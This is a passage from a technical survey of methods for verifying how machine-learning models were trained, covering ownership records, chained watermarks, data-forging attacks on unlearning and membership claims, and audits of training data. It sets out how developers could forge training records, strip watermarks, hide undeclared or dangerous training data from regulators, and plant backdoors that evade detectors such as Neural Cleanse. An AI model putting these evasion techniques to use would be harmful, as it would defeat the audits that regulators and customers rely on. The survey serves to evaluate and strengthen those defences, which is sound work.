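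Measuring mutual information directly is impractical with so many weights, so the verifier tries to recover useful data from the checkpoints instead:

1. Check the structure of the record and test the starting weights, as in the original scheme.
2. Create a small set of synthetic pictures and pick a random stretch of the record. Train from its first checkpoint on the synthetic pictures, using the prover's algorithm, and measure the distance to its last checkpoint.
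3. Adjust the pictures to reduce that distance, and repeat with other stretches. The experiments used 300 rounds.
4. Train three new networks on the finished pictures and measure their average accuracy on real test pictures.
5. Award ownership to the record whose pictures gave the highest accuracy.

Researchers originally developed this technique, trajectory matching, to compress large datasets into small ones. The verifier never sees the training data but needs test data of the same kind.

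Chang and colleagues compared each honest record with seven forged ones. The table shows the accuracy from the honest record divided by the accuracy from the most successful forgery. A ratio below 1 means the verifier would have awarded the model to a thief. The largest synthetic sets had 500 images for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for CIFAR-100.

| Dataset and network | 100 synthetic pictures | Largest synthetic set |
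|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, three-layer network | 0.54 | 1.19 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.87 | 1.07 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 0.94 | 1.09 |
| CIFAR-100, three-layer network | 0.94 | 1.17 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 1.07 | 1.16 or 1.30 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | Did not converge | 1.41 |

The paper's tables are inconsistent about the largest set for CIFAR-100 and ResNet-18. The verifier picked the owner every time with the largest sets, but with 100 pictures it would have picked a thief in four of the five cases that converged. The ratios tend to be higher for larger networks and for the harder dataset, which Chang and colleagues take as a good sign for commercial models.

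The target-seeking loss was usually the strongest forgery because it involves real training on real data. At the other extreme, the honest record for ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 gave 10.8 times the accuracy of one straight-line forgery. Chang and colleagues tried only two strengths of the target-seeking penalty. A weaker penalty takes more computation but makes the forgery more like honest training, so a thief would look for a strength that still saves computation and beats the owner's score. The honest record's lead of 7%, averaged over three networks, is a small margin against such a search.

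Chang and colleagues define cost as running time but don't report how long their forgeries or their verification took. The verifier has to run 300 rounds of adjustment and train three networks for every record. Larger synthetic sets improve detection but take more time. Applying the method to large language models would require trajectory matching that works on text and needs much less computation. Chang and colleagues warn that a wrong decision could have serious legal consequences and call for a strict proof that an implementation works correctly.

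The method offers no obvious help against distillation, since a distilled copy comes with a record of real training on realistic data.

### Linking watermarks through training

*PoLO* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) embeds evidence of training in the model itself instead of relying on re-execution. It uses *watermarks*, patterns of bits hidden in the weights that only someone with the right key can read. An ordinary watermark in a finished model supports a claim of ownership but does not provide evidence of the work behind the model. PoLO embeds a new watermark at every stage of training and derives each one from the previous stage.

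The prover first gets a secret random number, a *nonce*, from the verifier. Training then proceeds in stages that Deng and colleagues call *shards*:

1. Compute a hash of the last shard's final weights, the shard number, the nonce and the prover's identity. The hash determines the new watermark, its key and its positions in the network.
2. Train on the normal task with an extra term in the loss that pushes the selected weights towards the watermark. Finish with a direct adjustment of those weights.
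3. When 99% of the bits are readable, add random noise to some of the other weights to protect the training data, and save the result as a checkpoint.
4. Start the next shard from that checkpoint.

In the experiments, a shard took one to three epochs. To check a shard, the verifier requests its final checkpoint and the checkpoint before that, computes the expected watermark from the earlier checkpoint, and reads the actual watermark from the later one. The shard passes if at least 70% of the bits match and the model is accurate enough on public test data. Unrelated weights would match about half the bits, and with 512 independent bits, their chance of matching 70% is less than one in a billion billion.

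When an owner sells a model, the parties add a shard with the buyer's identity, so the record also shows the transfer. Changing an earlier checkpoint changes its hash and invalidates the watermark after it.

PoLO's check doesn't involve training data or a tolerance for rounding noise, so the forgeries that exploit re-execution don't apply. But because the verifier doesn't rerun any training, they can't tell which data the prover used or whether each step was correct. PoLO therefore can't replace re-execution for a customer who wants to know that a provider followed the agreed training procedure.

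#### What checking and forging cost

Deng and colleagues tested PoLO on eight combinations of dataset and network, with watermarks of 512, 1,024 and 2,048 bits. Accuracy stayed roughly the same at all three lengths. Checking every shard took 1.4% to 20% of the training time, though the paper's abstract gives 1.5% to 10%. The paper compares this with a verifier who reruns nearly all of the training. Top-Q checking reruns only 12.8% of it in the ResNet-20 example, so PoLO saves much less time compared with a verifier who makes spot checks.

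Another test used LLaMA-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, fine-tuned on about 1,000 text samples. Checking took less than a minute, while re-execution took 77 minutes.

In a test of whether a thief could claim ownership of a watermarked model, the forger had all the owner's checkpoints but not the watermark keys. In one attack, the forger overwrote selected weights with a new watermark. This took less than six minutes, but at least 91% of the owner's watermark bits survived, and the model's accuracy fell by 12 to 50 percentage points.

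In the other attack, the forger also had the training data and fine-tuned all the weights to embed a new watermark. Accuracy fell by less than 6 points, and the forged watermark was typically more than 95% readable, enough to pass verification. The attack took between 1.03 and 4.5 times as long as honest training. Deng and colleagues count a forgery as a failure if it takes at least as much computation as training. But a thief also avoids the many failed experiments the owner may have paid for before finding settings that worked.

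The owner's watermark survived this attack less well than the abstract's figure of over 90% suggests. In four of the 24 settings, it fell below the 70% that the verifier requires:

| Dataset and network | Watermark size | Owner's bits still readable | Accuracy before and after | Time relative to honest training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, TextCNN | 2,048 bits | 69.8% | 91.0%, 90.4% | 2.1 |
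| AG News, MiniBERT | 1,024 bits | 64.5% | 92.1%, 91.6% | 1.7 |
| AG News, MiniBERT | 512 bits | 64.3% | 91.8%, 91.6% | 1.8 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 512 bits | 63.5% | 73.2%, 72.2% | 2.7 |

In these cases, a thief who paid about two or three times the cost of training would get an accurate model in which the verifier no longer detects the owner's watermark. A lower threshold would help the owner, and even at 60%, unrelated weights would pass a 512-bit test only about three times in a million.

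#### Two watermarks in one model

In the other 20 settings, both watermarks could pass. Deng and colleagues argue that the thief still fails because the verifier can attribute the model to the owner, but the verifier would need a rule for deciding whose watermark came first. Since it issues the nonces, it could compare the dates it issued them.

*Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a different rule for its own watermarking scheme. Each party must produce an unmarked original and a version that contains only their own watermark. The thief might subtract the watermark they added to the stolen model and present the result as the original, but it would still contain the owner's watermark. An owner using PoLO could similarly show early checkpoints without the thief's watermark. Neither comparison works if the thief has made the owner's watermark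 unreadable.

PoLO's formal definition of security also has a gap. Under it, a forger receives the owner's checkpoints and wins by submitting a pair that passes the check, differs from the owner's pair and takes less work than training the shard. Changing one unmarked weight by a tiny amount meets all three conditions. This wouldn't help a thief, because the watermark still depends on the owner's identity. But the definition should require a watermark made with the forger's identity.

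A more practical problem is the theft of a model that has no watermark. The thief could get a nonce, start from the stolen weights and embed one watermark after another while training a little further. The verification procedure tests accuracy and watermarks, but not whether training started from random weights. High accuracy from the first shard might look suspicious, but the thief would have no earlier watermark to erase. The thief could also train on far less data than the owner, since the verifier never sees the data. Deng and colleagues tested only thefts of models that already had the owner's watermarks.

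PoLO limits its claims to marketplaces that refuse to list a model without a valid watermark, where a thief gains nothing just by removing the owner's watermark. The claims don't cover public model-sharing sites, private copying or distillation. No outside researchers appear to have published an attack on PoLO.

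## Swapping training batches without changing the weights

A developer who trained a model can still lie about which data they used. In *data forging*, the developer keeps the genuine checkpoints in the training record but replaces some of the listed batches with others that would have produced nearly the same weight updates. The developer needs to falsify only the steps that used the data they want to hide, whereas a thief who has only the final weights must invent a training history that leads to them.

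Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, gave the condition for a successful swap. A substitute batch B′ passes re-execution if

d(W(t+1), update(W(t), B′)) ≤ δ

Here update(W(t), B′) means the weights after one training step on B′ from the recorded checkpoint, and d is usually the ℓ2 distance.

### Finding a substitute batch

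Take a model with a single weight w that predicts y as w × x, and let the loss be ½(wx − y)². The gradient for one example is x(wx − y), and the gradient for a batch is the average over its examples. At w = 1, these two batches have no example in common:

| Batch | Examples (x, y) | Gradients | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | (1, 3) and (2, 4) | −2 and −4 | −3 |
| Substitute | (3, 4) and (1, 4) | −3 and −3 | −3 |

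With a learning rate of 0.1, either batch moves w from 1 to 1.3, so no one can tell from the checkpoints which one the developer used. The batches match only at this weight. At w = 1.3, their average gradients are −2.25 and −1.5, and the same swap would leave an error. The developer therefore has to find a new substitute each time the hidden example comes up, usually once per epoch.

In a network with 60,000 weights, 60,000 numbers have to match at once, so the developer settles for an approximation. Thudi and colleagues search for one at random:

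1. Draw some examples from the dataset, leaving out the one to hide.
2. Put together many candidate batches from them.
3. Take one training step on each candidate from the recorded checkpoint, and keep the candidate that ends closest to the next recorded checkpoint.

A second method replaces only the hidden example, using its nearest neighbour in the same class. For example, it would swap a handwritten 7 for the most similar other picture of a 7. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues found in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) that the two methods perform about equally well.

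Thudi and colleagues tested their search on LeNet-5 and MNIST's 60,000 handwritten digits. With 1,000 digits per batch, the error was around 10⁻⁶ in 100 trials. Smaller batches gave much larger errors. The error stayed below 10⁻⁴ even when the candidates came from only 1,000 of the digits, which suggests that a small part of a dataset could substitute for the rest.

Large batches make forging easier because averaging evens out the differences between examples. If single gradients typically lie a distance σ from the mean, averages over b examples lie about σ/√b from it, so two large batches from the same source give similar updates. Thudi and colleagues prove that, for any δ above zero, the probability that one dataset can be forged with another from the same source approaches 1 as b grows without limit.

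However, the guarantee requires very large batches. Suppose the update from a single example typically differs from the average by 0.01. The inequality behind the proof becomes informative about coming within 10⁻⁶ of the average only when a batch has more than (0.01 / 10⁻⁶)², or 100 million, examples. The theorem shows that forgeable datasets exist, but a developer with 60,000 images of digits has to rely on the search.

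### Claiming that data was unlearned

Privacy laws such as the European Union's GDPR let people withdraw their data. A developer who has already trained on it is then expected to remove its effect from the model. Researchers call this *machine unlearning*. *Exact* unlearning means retraining from scratch without the data. *Approximate* unlearning saves that work by adjusting the existing weights until they are close to what retraining might have produced.

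Thudi and colleagues argue that data forging makes the approximate definition of unlearning contradict itself. If a valid record without the person's data leads to the current weights, then retraining could have produced those weights, and the developer can claim to have unlearned the data by doing nothing. A training record offered as proof of exact unlearning has the same weakness, since the developer can edit the old record instead of retraining. They conclude that unlearning can't be defined as a property of the weights or checkpoints, and that an auditor has to verify the procedure that produced them.

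The conclusion about definitions seems right, but the practical threat depends on what the auditor has seen before. If the developer committed to the hashes of all batches during the original run, the edited record contradicts that commitment, so the developer has to present it as a new run. But all its checkpoints match those of the old run, which wouldn't happen with honest retraining because rounding noise alone makes two full runs diverge.

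An early commitment gives less protection against a developer who planned the deception. A developer who knows from the start that certain data are illegal can search for substitutes during training and commit to those instead.

### Rebutting a membership accusation

A *membership inference attack* is an attempt to infer from a trained model whether a particular example was in its training data. Many attacks check whether the model's loss on the example is unusually low, since networks tend to do better on examples they were trained on. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) proposed that a developer accused of training on an example could answer with a *proof of repudiation*, a training record that leads to almost the same model without that example.

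Unlike the method above, theirs reruns the training on the substitute batches. The forged model ends up slightly different from the disputed one, but they argue that this doesn't matter if attacks produce the same result on both.

They trained LeNet-5 on MNIST and two larger networks on CIFAR-10, for 20 epochs with 100 examples per batch, and drew 200 candidates for each substitute. Hiding one digit thus takes 20 searches, or 4,000 gradient computations, compared with 12,000 for the original training. Rerunning the whole path adds another 12,000. To prepare a rebuttal for every example in advance, a developer would need n × M × T computations, where n is the number of examples, M the number of candidates and T the number of training steps. Kong and colleagues reduce this by sharing. At each step they split the dataset into κ parts and find one substitute for each part, and they let each finished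 record serve for λ examples. The total becomes

κMT + nT/λ

With 50,000 examples, 200 candidates, κ = 5 and λ = 10, this is 1,667 times less. (The paper gives this ratio for 5,000 examples, but its formula then yields only 667.)

They tested the forged models with five attacks and report valid rebuttals for at least 98.8% of MNIST and 87.8% of CIFAR-10. Verdicts on the contested examples disagreed in up to 1.31% of cases for MNIST and 12.4% for CIFAR-10, which implies slightly lower figures of 98.69% and 87.6%.

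Agreement between verdicts is weaker evidence than these percentages suggest. LiRA, an attack designed to produce few false positives, gave different verdicts for at most 0.63% of the contested examples. But an attack designed this way labels few examples as members, and two verdicts of "not a member" also count as agreement. The forged model is also not a fair example of a model that never depended on the contested data, because the search selected its batches to imitate updates that did.

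It is much harder for a developer to deny having trained on an unusual example. In logistic regression, a simple method for yes-or-no predictions, the gradient for an example is a multiple of its input values. If only one patient in a medical dataset has a rare diagnosis, only that patient's record can change the weight for the diagnosis, and no batch of other patients will reproduce the update. Kong and colleagues prove a version of this result and expect the same difficulty with outliers in general. People poorly represented in a dataset therefore remain exposed to membership attacks.

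The list of batches may also reveal the forgery. Kong and colleagues found that forged records use all examples about equally often over the whole run, but a verifier could apply a stricter test by looking for repeats within each epoch. The original proof-of-learning scheme shuffles the dataset at the start of each epoch, so no example should appear twice in the same epoch. A substitute batch drawn from the rest of the dataset will almost always repeat examples from other batches, and the verifier can see this from the index numbers without rerunning any training. The test is less useful against a single swap. In the ResNet-20 runs, 390 batches of 128 pictures left 80 of the 50,000 pictures unused in each epoch, and the developer could take the replacement from those.

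Kong and colleagues argue that the developer only has to raise a reasonable doubt, since the accuser carries the burden of proof. This defense is weaker if the court demands the accused model's own training record, because the last checkpoint in that record should match the deployed weights exactly, and the rerun model's weights don't.

### How forged errors compare with rounding noise

Early papers on data forging called their errors small without measuring how much honest reruns differ. Suliman and colleagues measured both the forging errors and this variation. They trained four networks, with between 1,601 and 5.7 million weights, on tabular, image and text data. They saved a checkpoint at every step and reran each step ten times, then forged batches in the same records.

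The honest errors were tiny. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the largest was about 10⁻⁸ for LeNet on MNIST and no more than 10⁻⁶ for any of the networks, and it didn't grow with the number of weights. Training partly in a 16-bit format, which is faster but keeps fewer digits, made the errors larger:

| Number format | Largest honest error, LeNet on MNIST | Forged error with the whole batch replaced, all networks |
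|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | about 10⁻⁸ | at least 10,000 times the honest error |
| float16 | 9 × 10⁻⁶ | at least 10,000 times the honest error |
| bfloat16 | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | about 100 times the honest error |

On this basis, the forged error for LeNet in 32-bit arithmetic is at least 10⁻⁴, at least a hundred times the error Thudi and colleagues reported for the same kind of network, dataset and learning rate. They used large batches, which may explain part of the difference.

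Replacing one example in a batch is easier, because the other examples dilute the change. The error after a single swap ranged from about ten times to almost 100,000 times the honest error. Suliman and colleagues traced this variation to the loss. Once the network classifies an example confidently, that example's gradient is close to zero, and any other well-learned example can replace it. Early in training, gradients are large and good replacements are rare. In bfloat16 with batches of 100, the best single swaps produced errors no larger than honest noise.

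The developer has to hide every appearance of the example, including those in the first epochs. If the verifier checked all 20 swaps over 20 epochs, and each had a 90% chance of passing, all 20 would pass only 12% of the time. If the verifier instead reran 1,000 of 12,000 steps at random, there would be an 18% chance that it checked none of the swaps.

For LeNet in 32-bit arithmetic, any tolerance δ between the honest error and 10⁻⁴ would reject the whole-batch swaps, but the honest error can vary with the hardware. Suliman and colleagues describe a verifier who measures an error of 10⁻⁸ on an RTX 4090 graphics chip and sets δ accordingly. An honest developer who trained on a Tesla V100 could have an error of 10⁻⁶ and would fail. Raising δ to 10⁻⁶ would let this developer pass and still reject whole-batch swaps, but it would also let some single swaps through.

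The tolerances in the earlier proof-of-learning papers are far too loose to catch swapped batches. The tolerance Jia and colleagues suggest in their blog post is about 0.7 for ResNet-20, whereas Suliman and colleagues put the errors of existing forging attacks at around 0.01 in one comparison. The networks differ, but a verifier with a tolerance near 0.7 would accept almost any swap. Fang and colleagues' relative tolerance with α = 1 wouldn't help much either, because a good substitute batch produces an error much smaller than the update itself.

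Suliman and colleagues also gave their verifier a checkpoint for every step. Developers of large models save far fewer, and with 100 steps between checkpoints, the effect of one swapped example could disappear in the accumulated noise.

### Whether an exact substitute exists

Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues argued in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) that a verifier should tolerate no error when rerunning a training record. They reasoned that the computation is deterministic with the original seeds, software and hardware, so any error is a sign of cheating. According to Suliman and colleagues, Baluta's group proved that existing methods can't find a substitute batch with exactly the same gradient for the models and datasets used in earlier forging papers. Suliman and colleagues confirmed that rerunning a record on the same type of chip gives zero error once the software's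 automatic speed optimisations are off. But they object that a verifier often doesn't have the original hardware, and that an honest record would fail without it.

The proof by Baluta and colleagues covers substitutes drawn from the existing dataset. A developer might also invent examples, much as Zhang and colleagues altered pictures to steer an update. Suliman and colleagues examined this for fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from all units in the layer before. If each batch contains a single example with an ordinary class label, no other example gives the same gradient. For larger batches, they prove that infinitely many substitutes exist if

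d × b > h × (d + b)

where d is the number of input values per example, b the batch size and h the number of units in the first hidden layer. The developer can change d × b pixel values. These changes must leave the input to every hidden unit as it was, which takes h × b equations, and must cancel out in the gradient of the first layer, which takes another h × d. If there are more unknowns than equations, there are infinitely many solutions.

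MNIST pictures have 784 pixels. With 8 hidden units and a batch of 32 pictures, the developer has 25,088 unknowns and 6,528 equations. With 100 hidden units, the batch must contain at least 115 pictures to meet the condition. With 784 or more hidden units, no batch size meets it.

Suliman and colleagues built such a batch, and its error was about 10⁻⁷. But the equations allow any real number as a pixel value, while a valid picture has only whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a verifier would immediately reject a value such as −3.7. Suliman and colleagues know of no efficient method for finding a valid solution and conjecture that no such method exists, but have not proved it. In an earlier paper, *Data Forging Is Harder Than You Think* (2024), some of the same researchers adjusted pictures step by step to match a gradient but never came close enough.

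*The Measure of Deception* (2025) bounds the volume of the set of examples that could replace a given one within a chosen tolerance, which indicates how much freedom a developer has to swap examples. Converting this volume into a probability requires assumptions about the data distribution. The analysis also assumes a smooth loss function, which excludes many common networks.

### Choosing the batches at random

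Even a tolerance of zero does not prevent forgery if the developer actually trains on the substitute batches. A developer asked to delete a photograph can retrain the model, choosing at each step a batch that omits the photograph but changes the weights in nearly the same way as an old batch that included it. Every step is genuine and none uses the photograph, but the weights follow nearly the same path as before.

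In *zkUnlearner*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) try to prevent such swaps by taking the choice of batches away from the developer. Their system uses zero-knowledge proofs to show, without revealing the data or the model, that the developer retrained correctly. If one of 1,024 examples is deleted and each batch holds ten, a developer who picks freely can choose from about 3.3 × 10²³ batches at each step. If batches are assigned at random, the developer gets 103 per epoch and can't exchange any.

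The random numbers come from a *verifiable random function*. The developer uses a secret key to compute a random-looking number from each input, along with a proof that anyone can check with the matching public key. These numbers determine which examples go into each batch. If one random batch in a hundred were a good enough substitute, a developer who drew 200 candidates would have an 87% chance of finding one, compared with 1% for a single assigned batch.

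Wang and colleagues prove that random assignment makes forgery less likely, but they can't say how unlikely, because nobody knows how often a random batch comes close enough. The holder of the secret key can compute all the numbers in advance, so a developer who could choose the key or the inputs late could try several and keep the most convenient order. Registering both before training would prevent this.

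### When the dataset contains near-copies

Random batches don't help if another example, which Wang and colleagues call a *gradient replica*, has almost the same gradient as the deleted one. For instance, two people may have uploaded nearly the same photograph, and only one wants theirs removed. Retraining still uses the other photograph, which influences the model in much the same way as the deleted one.

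Wang and colleagues propose a test to find such examples. Before each update, the developer proves in zero knowledge whether the gradient of any example in the batch lies within a distance ξ of the deleted example's gradient:

‖∇L(x) − ∇L(x_deleted)‖ ≤ ξ

The test compares examples one at a time, so it misses substitutes that match the original update only in combination. In the one-weight model above, suppose the developer has to delete (2, 4), whose gradient is −4. The two substitutes have gradients of −3, so the test flags neither at a threshold of 0.5, yet together they reproduce the original update exactly. Wang and colleagues rely on the random batches to make such combinations rare.

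A fixed threshold may cause false alarms late in training. Suliman and colleagues observed that well-learned examples have gradients close to zero, so the gradients of many unrelated pictures could fall within ξ of the deleted picture's gradient. The developer also has to keep the deleted example throughout retraining to compute its gradient, which is awkward after a request to erase it.

The published timings are for very small models. On a desktop processor, the similarity proof took 0.62 seconds for a batch of 50 examples and a linear model with four inputs. Proving one training step took 0.94 seconds for a network with four inputs, four hidden units and four outputs. At that rate, proving 12,000 steps would take about three hours. LeNet-5 has more than a thousand times as many weights as this network.

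Wang and colleagues do not settle what the developer should do when the test finds a near-copy. The developer could delete it too, but its owner may want it kept, and each extra deletion takes more computation. Deleting near-copies automatically would also let someone force the removal of a competitor's data by uploading a copy and then asking for that copy to be deleted.

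## Testing a developer's account of its training data

A developer who reports its training data to a regulator has usually done the training and has a true record of it, but may submit a false one. The false record might leave out a collection of texts on writing cyber-exploits, or list safety training that never took place.

### What counts as a true account

Yonadav Shavit defined this task in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* and called it *proof of training transcript*. The transcript is a training record (M, D, W), where M is the settings, D is the batches in order, and W is the checkpoints. A protocol consists of rules that the prover follows when training and reporting, and a test that the verifier runs on the result. The test must accept a true record with high probability.

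Shavit calls the protocol *J-efficient* if the test takes at most J time, and *F-hard* if no algorithm running in less than F time can turn a true record into a substantially different one that passes with more than a chosen probability. Two records are substantially different if their data differ by at least a set number of insertions and deletions, or their settings differ by at least a set distance.

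The forger's algorithm starts from the true record, which someone who steals a model never has. F also has to be as large as possible, because a developer might pay twice the cost of training to hide a forbidden run.

Some forgeries under this definition are trivial. A developer could claim that the finished weights are the random initial weights and that no training has happened yet, or report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. To prevent this, Shavit proposes requiring every run to start from weights produced by a public generator from a short seed.

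The verifier can gain an advantage by keeping some tests secret. The developer then has to commit to a record without knowing every test it must pass, which could deter a developer who, as Shavit assumes, breaks the rules only if they expect to look compliant. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly doesn't disclose all its methods for detecting nuclear activity.

Choi and colleagues studied this problem under the name proof-of-training-data. Their formal definition requires the verifier to reject any record whose dataset differs at all from the true one, but they designed their tests to catch larger differences.

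### Deriving the seed from the data

In their protocol, the prover computes the random seed s from the dataset before training:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

H is a public hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, and ∘ joins two strings end to end. The developer chooses r, a 32-bit number, which lets them repeat an experiment with a different seed. Public generators turn the seed s into the starting weights and the order of the examples. The last examples in that order form the *validation set*, which the developer must not train on.

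Changing even one comma in a document changes its hash, which changes the seed, the starting weights and the order of the documents. If a developer removes a document from the list after training, the verifier will compute a different seed from the shorter list and get starting weights that don't match the first checkpoint. For this check, the verifier needs only the hashes of the documents.

A developer who wants to lie has to choose a false list of training data in advance, derive the seed from it, and then depart from it during the run. Most of the other tests are designed to detect such departures.

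The seed also makes it harder to steer training with invented examples. A forger has to know the weights at a given step to design a batch that moves them in a chosen direction. But adding that batch to the dataset changes the starting weights and the order of the data, so the weights at that step would differ from the ones the forger used to design it.

Shavit suggests that the chips used for training could log a hash of the data and settings at the start. This would prove that the developer committed to its claimed data and settings before the weights existed.

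### Tests on every segment

A *segment* is the training between two neighbouring checkpoints. Choi and colleagues apply tests that need little compute to every segment, then rerun only the segments that look suspicious and a few chosen at random.

Two of the tests that need little computation come from earlier work on proof-of-learning. The verifier calculates the average validation loss at every checkpoint and looks for sudden jumps. It also compares the length of each update with those of its neighbours. As in the original scheme, this comparison exposes joined runs. It also exposes large amounts of undeclared data, which make an update longer than expected.

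The *memorisation test* is new. A language model does better on text it has just trained on than on similar text it has never seen, and the advantage fades as training continues. Choi and colleagues measure it for an example d and weights W as

M(d, W) = average loss on the validation set − loss on d

Suppose a segment includes an article about glaciers. Before the segment, the average validation loss is 3.20 and the loss on the article is 3.25, so M is −0.05. After it, the validation loss is 3.18 and the loss on the article is 2.98, so M is 0.20. M has risen by 0.25. The loss on the article fell by 0.27, but 0.02 of that is general improvement, which also appears in the validation loss.

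The score for a single article is weak evidence, because some texts are easier to predict than others and the losses fluctuate. The verifier therefore averages the scores over a sample, typically 1% of the segment's data. In honest runs, the average score for a segment's data was highest at the checkpoint immediately after that segment. If a developer made up the checkpoint, this peak should be missing.

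The verifier can use the same effect to confirm the order of the data. It takes a sample of the examples listed for a segment and counts how many gained more than the median across the whole training set. If the listed order is false, each example has an even chance of being above the median, so 65 or more out of 100 would be above it only about 0.2% of the time. The test can show which segment an example belongs to but not its position within the segment, so the developer has to save at least two checkpoints per epoch.

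#### Estimating how much data is missing

A developer might list a segment's data and train on only part of it. To estimate the missing share, the verifier finds the gain that marks off the bottom tenth of the validation examples, then counts how many of the listed examples fall below it:

λ = share of listed examples below the mark / share of validation examples below the mark

If the developer used all the examples and 1% of them fall below the mark, λ is 0.01 / 0.10, or 0.1. If the developer secretly skipped half of them, the skipped half behaves like validation data, and 10% of it falls below the mark. In total, 5.5% of the examples then fall below the mark (half of 10% plus half of 1%), and λ rises to 0.55.

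λ is in theory an upper bound on the missing share, but it can fall slightly below the true value, as it did in some of the experiments, because the validation examples don't always behave exactly like the skipped ones. A high λ doesn't prove that anything is missing, so the verifier treats it as a reason to re-execute the segment.

The derivation assumes that the developer skipped examples at random. A developer who wanted to avoid safety training would skip only safety examples. A verifier who suspected this could apply the estimate to the listed safety examples alone, where the skipped share would be much higher.

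#### What the tests cost

Calculating a loss takes about a third as much computation as a training step on the same example. For each segment, the verifier needs losses on 1% of the listed data at two checkpoints. It also needs losses at a single checkpoint on two more samples of the same size, one of validation data and one of other training data. The total is 4 × 1% / 3, or about 1.3% of the original training computation.

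This figure excludes re-execution, which Choi and colleagues still treat as the decisive test. They measure the reproduction error relative to the length of the updates. Their main training run had 18 segments, so re-executing one adds 5.6%, more than four times as much as all the other tests combined. The protocol always re-executes some randomly chosen segments, partly because undeclared data in every segment would make all the updates longer, so none would stand out.

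### Which false accounts the tests exposed

The main experiments used GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, trained on the web pages in the OpenWebText collection. Training took 18,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, and covered 8.8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in just under one epoch. Choi and colleagues also tested published checkpoints of three Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights, whose developers had released the exact order of the training data.

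| False account | Tests that exposed it | Smallest case tested on GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs joined together | Length of the update; memorisation of earlier segments | One join |
| Checkpoints placed on a line between two real ones | Memorisation | Line from the fifth checkpoint to the last |
| Listed data left out | Estimate of missing data | 5% of a segment |
| Undeclared data from another source | Length of the update; re-execution | 5% of a segment |
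| Undeclared data from the same source | Length of the update; re-execution | 50% of a segment |

In the joined record, the model after the join showed no memorisation of the segments listed before the join, which a verifier can detect without retraining anything. The record with interpolated checkpoints had a smooth loss curve, so a verifier who looked only at the loss would have accepted it. The memorisation test detected this forgery using 1% of the data.

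The memorisation test can't detect undeclared data, because the verifier doesn't have the hidden examples and can't calculate their losses. In these experiments, adding even 5% undeclared computer code to the training data of a model trained on web pages noticeably lengthened the update. The corresponding test with undeclared web pages used 50%, so the smallest detectable amount is somewhere below that.

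In an earlier version of the paper, Choi and colleagues added 1/32 (about 3%) more data from the same source to single training segments of the smallest Pythia model, and could detect the addition by re-executing the segments. They could detect it from the length of the update only in the middle of training. The published version omits this experiment and claims less about small additions.

Percentages of a segment can make the tests seem more sensitive than they are. Each GPT-2 segment contains about 490 million tokens, so 5% is roughly 25 million tokens, which is the length of about 200 novels but only 0.28% of the data in the whole run. A developer could train on a few manuals on a dangerous subject and remain far below the smallest amount these experiments detected. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet detect copyright violations or backdoors for this reason.

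If a developer dropped listed data to make room for undeclared data, the length of the update might look normal. Choi and colleagues expect their estimate of missing data to detect the omission. They also note that misreported settings might hide a change in the weights, and that combinations of tricks might get past tests that catch each one separately. They leave these cases to future work.

The tests worked better on larger models. Memorisation was clearer in the Pythia model with 1 billion weights than in the one with 70 million. The estimate of missing data was too loose to use for the smallest model but worked for the other two. For the largest, it was only about 0.05 when the data was honestly reported and checkpoints were 5,000 steps apart. Memorisation weakened towards the end of training, as the learning rate fell, but was still visible in the largest model. All of these models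 are tiny by 2026 standards. Image models, which are trained on the same pictures many times, may need different tests.

### The claim to catch every published attack

Choi and colleagues say their procedures can catch all known attacks from the proof-of-learning literature. They demonstrated this for joined runs and interpolated checkpoints. For forgeries that use convenient starting weights or altered examples, they give an argument based on the seed but no experiment.

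The argument about starting weights uses a symmetry of neural networks. Rearranging the units in a hidden layer, together with their connections, does not change what the network computes. Ten units have 3,628,800 possible arrangements, and real layers have hundreds or thousands of units. Rearranging the random starting weights in this way rearranges the final weights to match, and the original and rearranged starts are equally likely. The chance of reaching one particular arrangement of the final weights should therefore be extremely small, and a forger who tried different seeds would have to train from each one to find out which weights it produced.

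This works only if the rearranged weights are far apart, which Choi and colleagues assume without proof in an argument they describe as informal. It fails for linear models, where every starting point leads to nearly the same final weights.

Choi and colleagues' defense against invented examples also has a gap. The seed prevents a forger from designing a batch for particular weights, but it wouldn't stop examples that pushed a network in the desired direction whatever its weights. They mention this possibility in the earlier version and say that nobody knew how to make such examples.

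The same version says that fixing the order of the data rules out the batch swaps of Kong and colleagues. This is true if the developer edits the list after training. But a developer who planned before training to deny using a single example would already have the right seed, and one example is far too little for these tests to detect.

The claim also covers only forgeries published by 2023. Chang and colleagues later tested a forgery that uses a target-seeking loss. It involves real training on real data, so the listed examples should leave normal traces of memorisation.

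"All known attacks" therefore overstates the experimental results. The tests do make crude forgeries much harder, because a made-up checkpoint must now show the effects of training on the right data.

### When a hired trainer plants a backdoor

A customer who pays for training knows what the data should be, because they supplied it. They want to know whether the trainer secretly added poisoned examples, which pair a trigger, such as an unusual phrase or a small mark in a picture, with the behaviour the attacker wants.

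Inspecting the finished model isn't always enough to find a backdoor, which is a reason to examine the training as well. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues proved that no method can detect backdoors in general without assumptions about the attacker, except when the data can take only a very small number of values. Methods that make such assumptions can fail when the assumptions are wrong. In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025), Jia, Wyllie and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse, a well-known program that tries to reconstruct the backdoor's trigger from the model. It missed half of the backdoored models when the trainer deliberately weakened the backdoor's traces.

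#### Checking the last layers after each step

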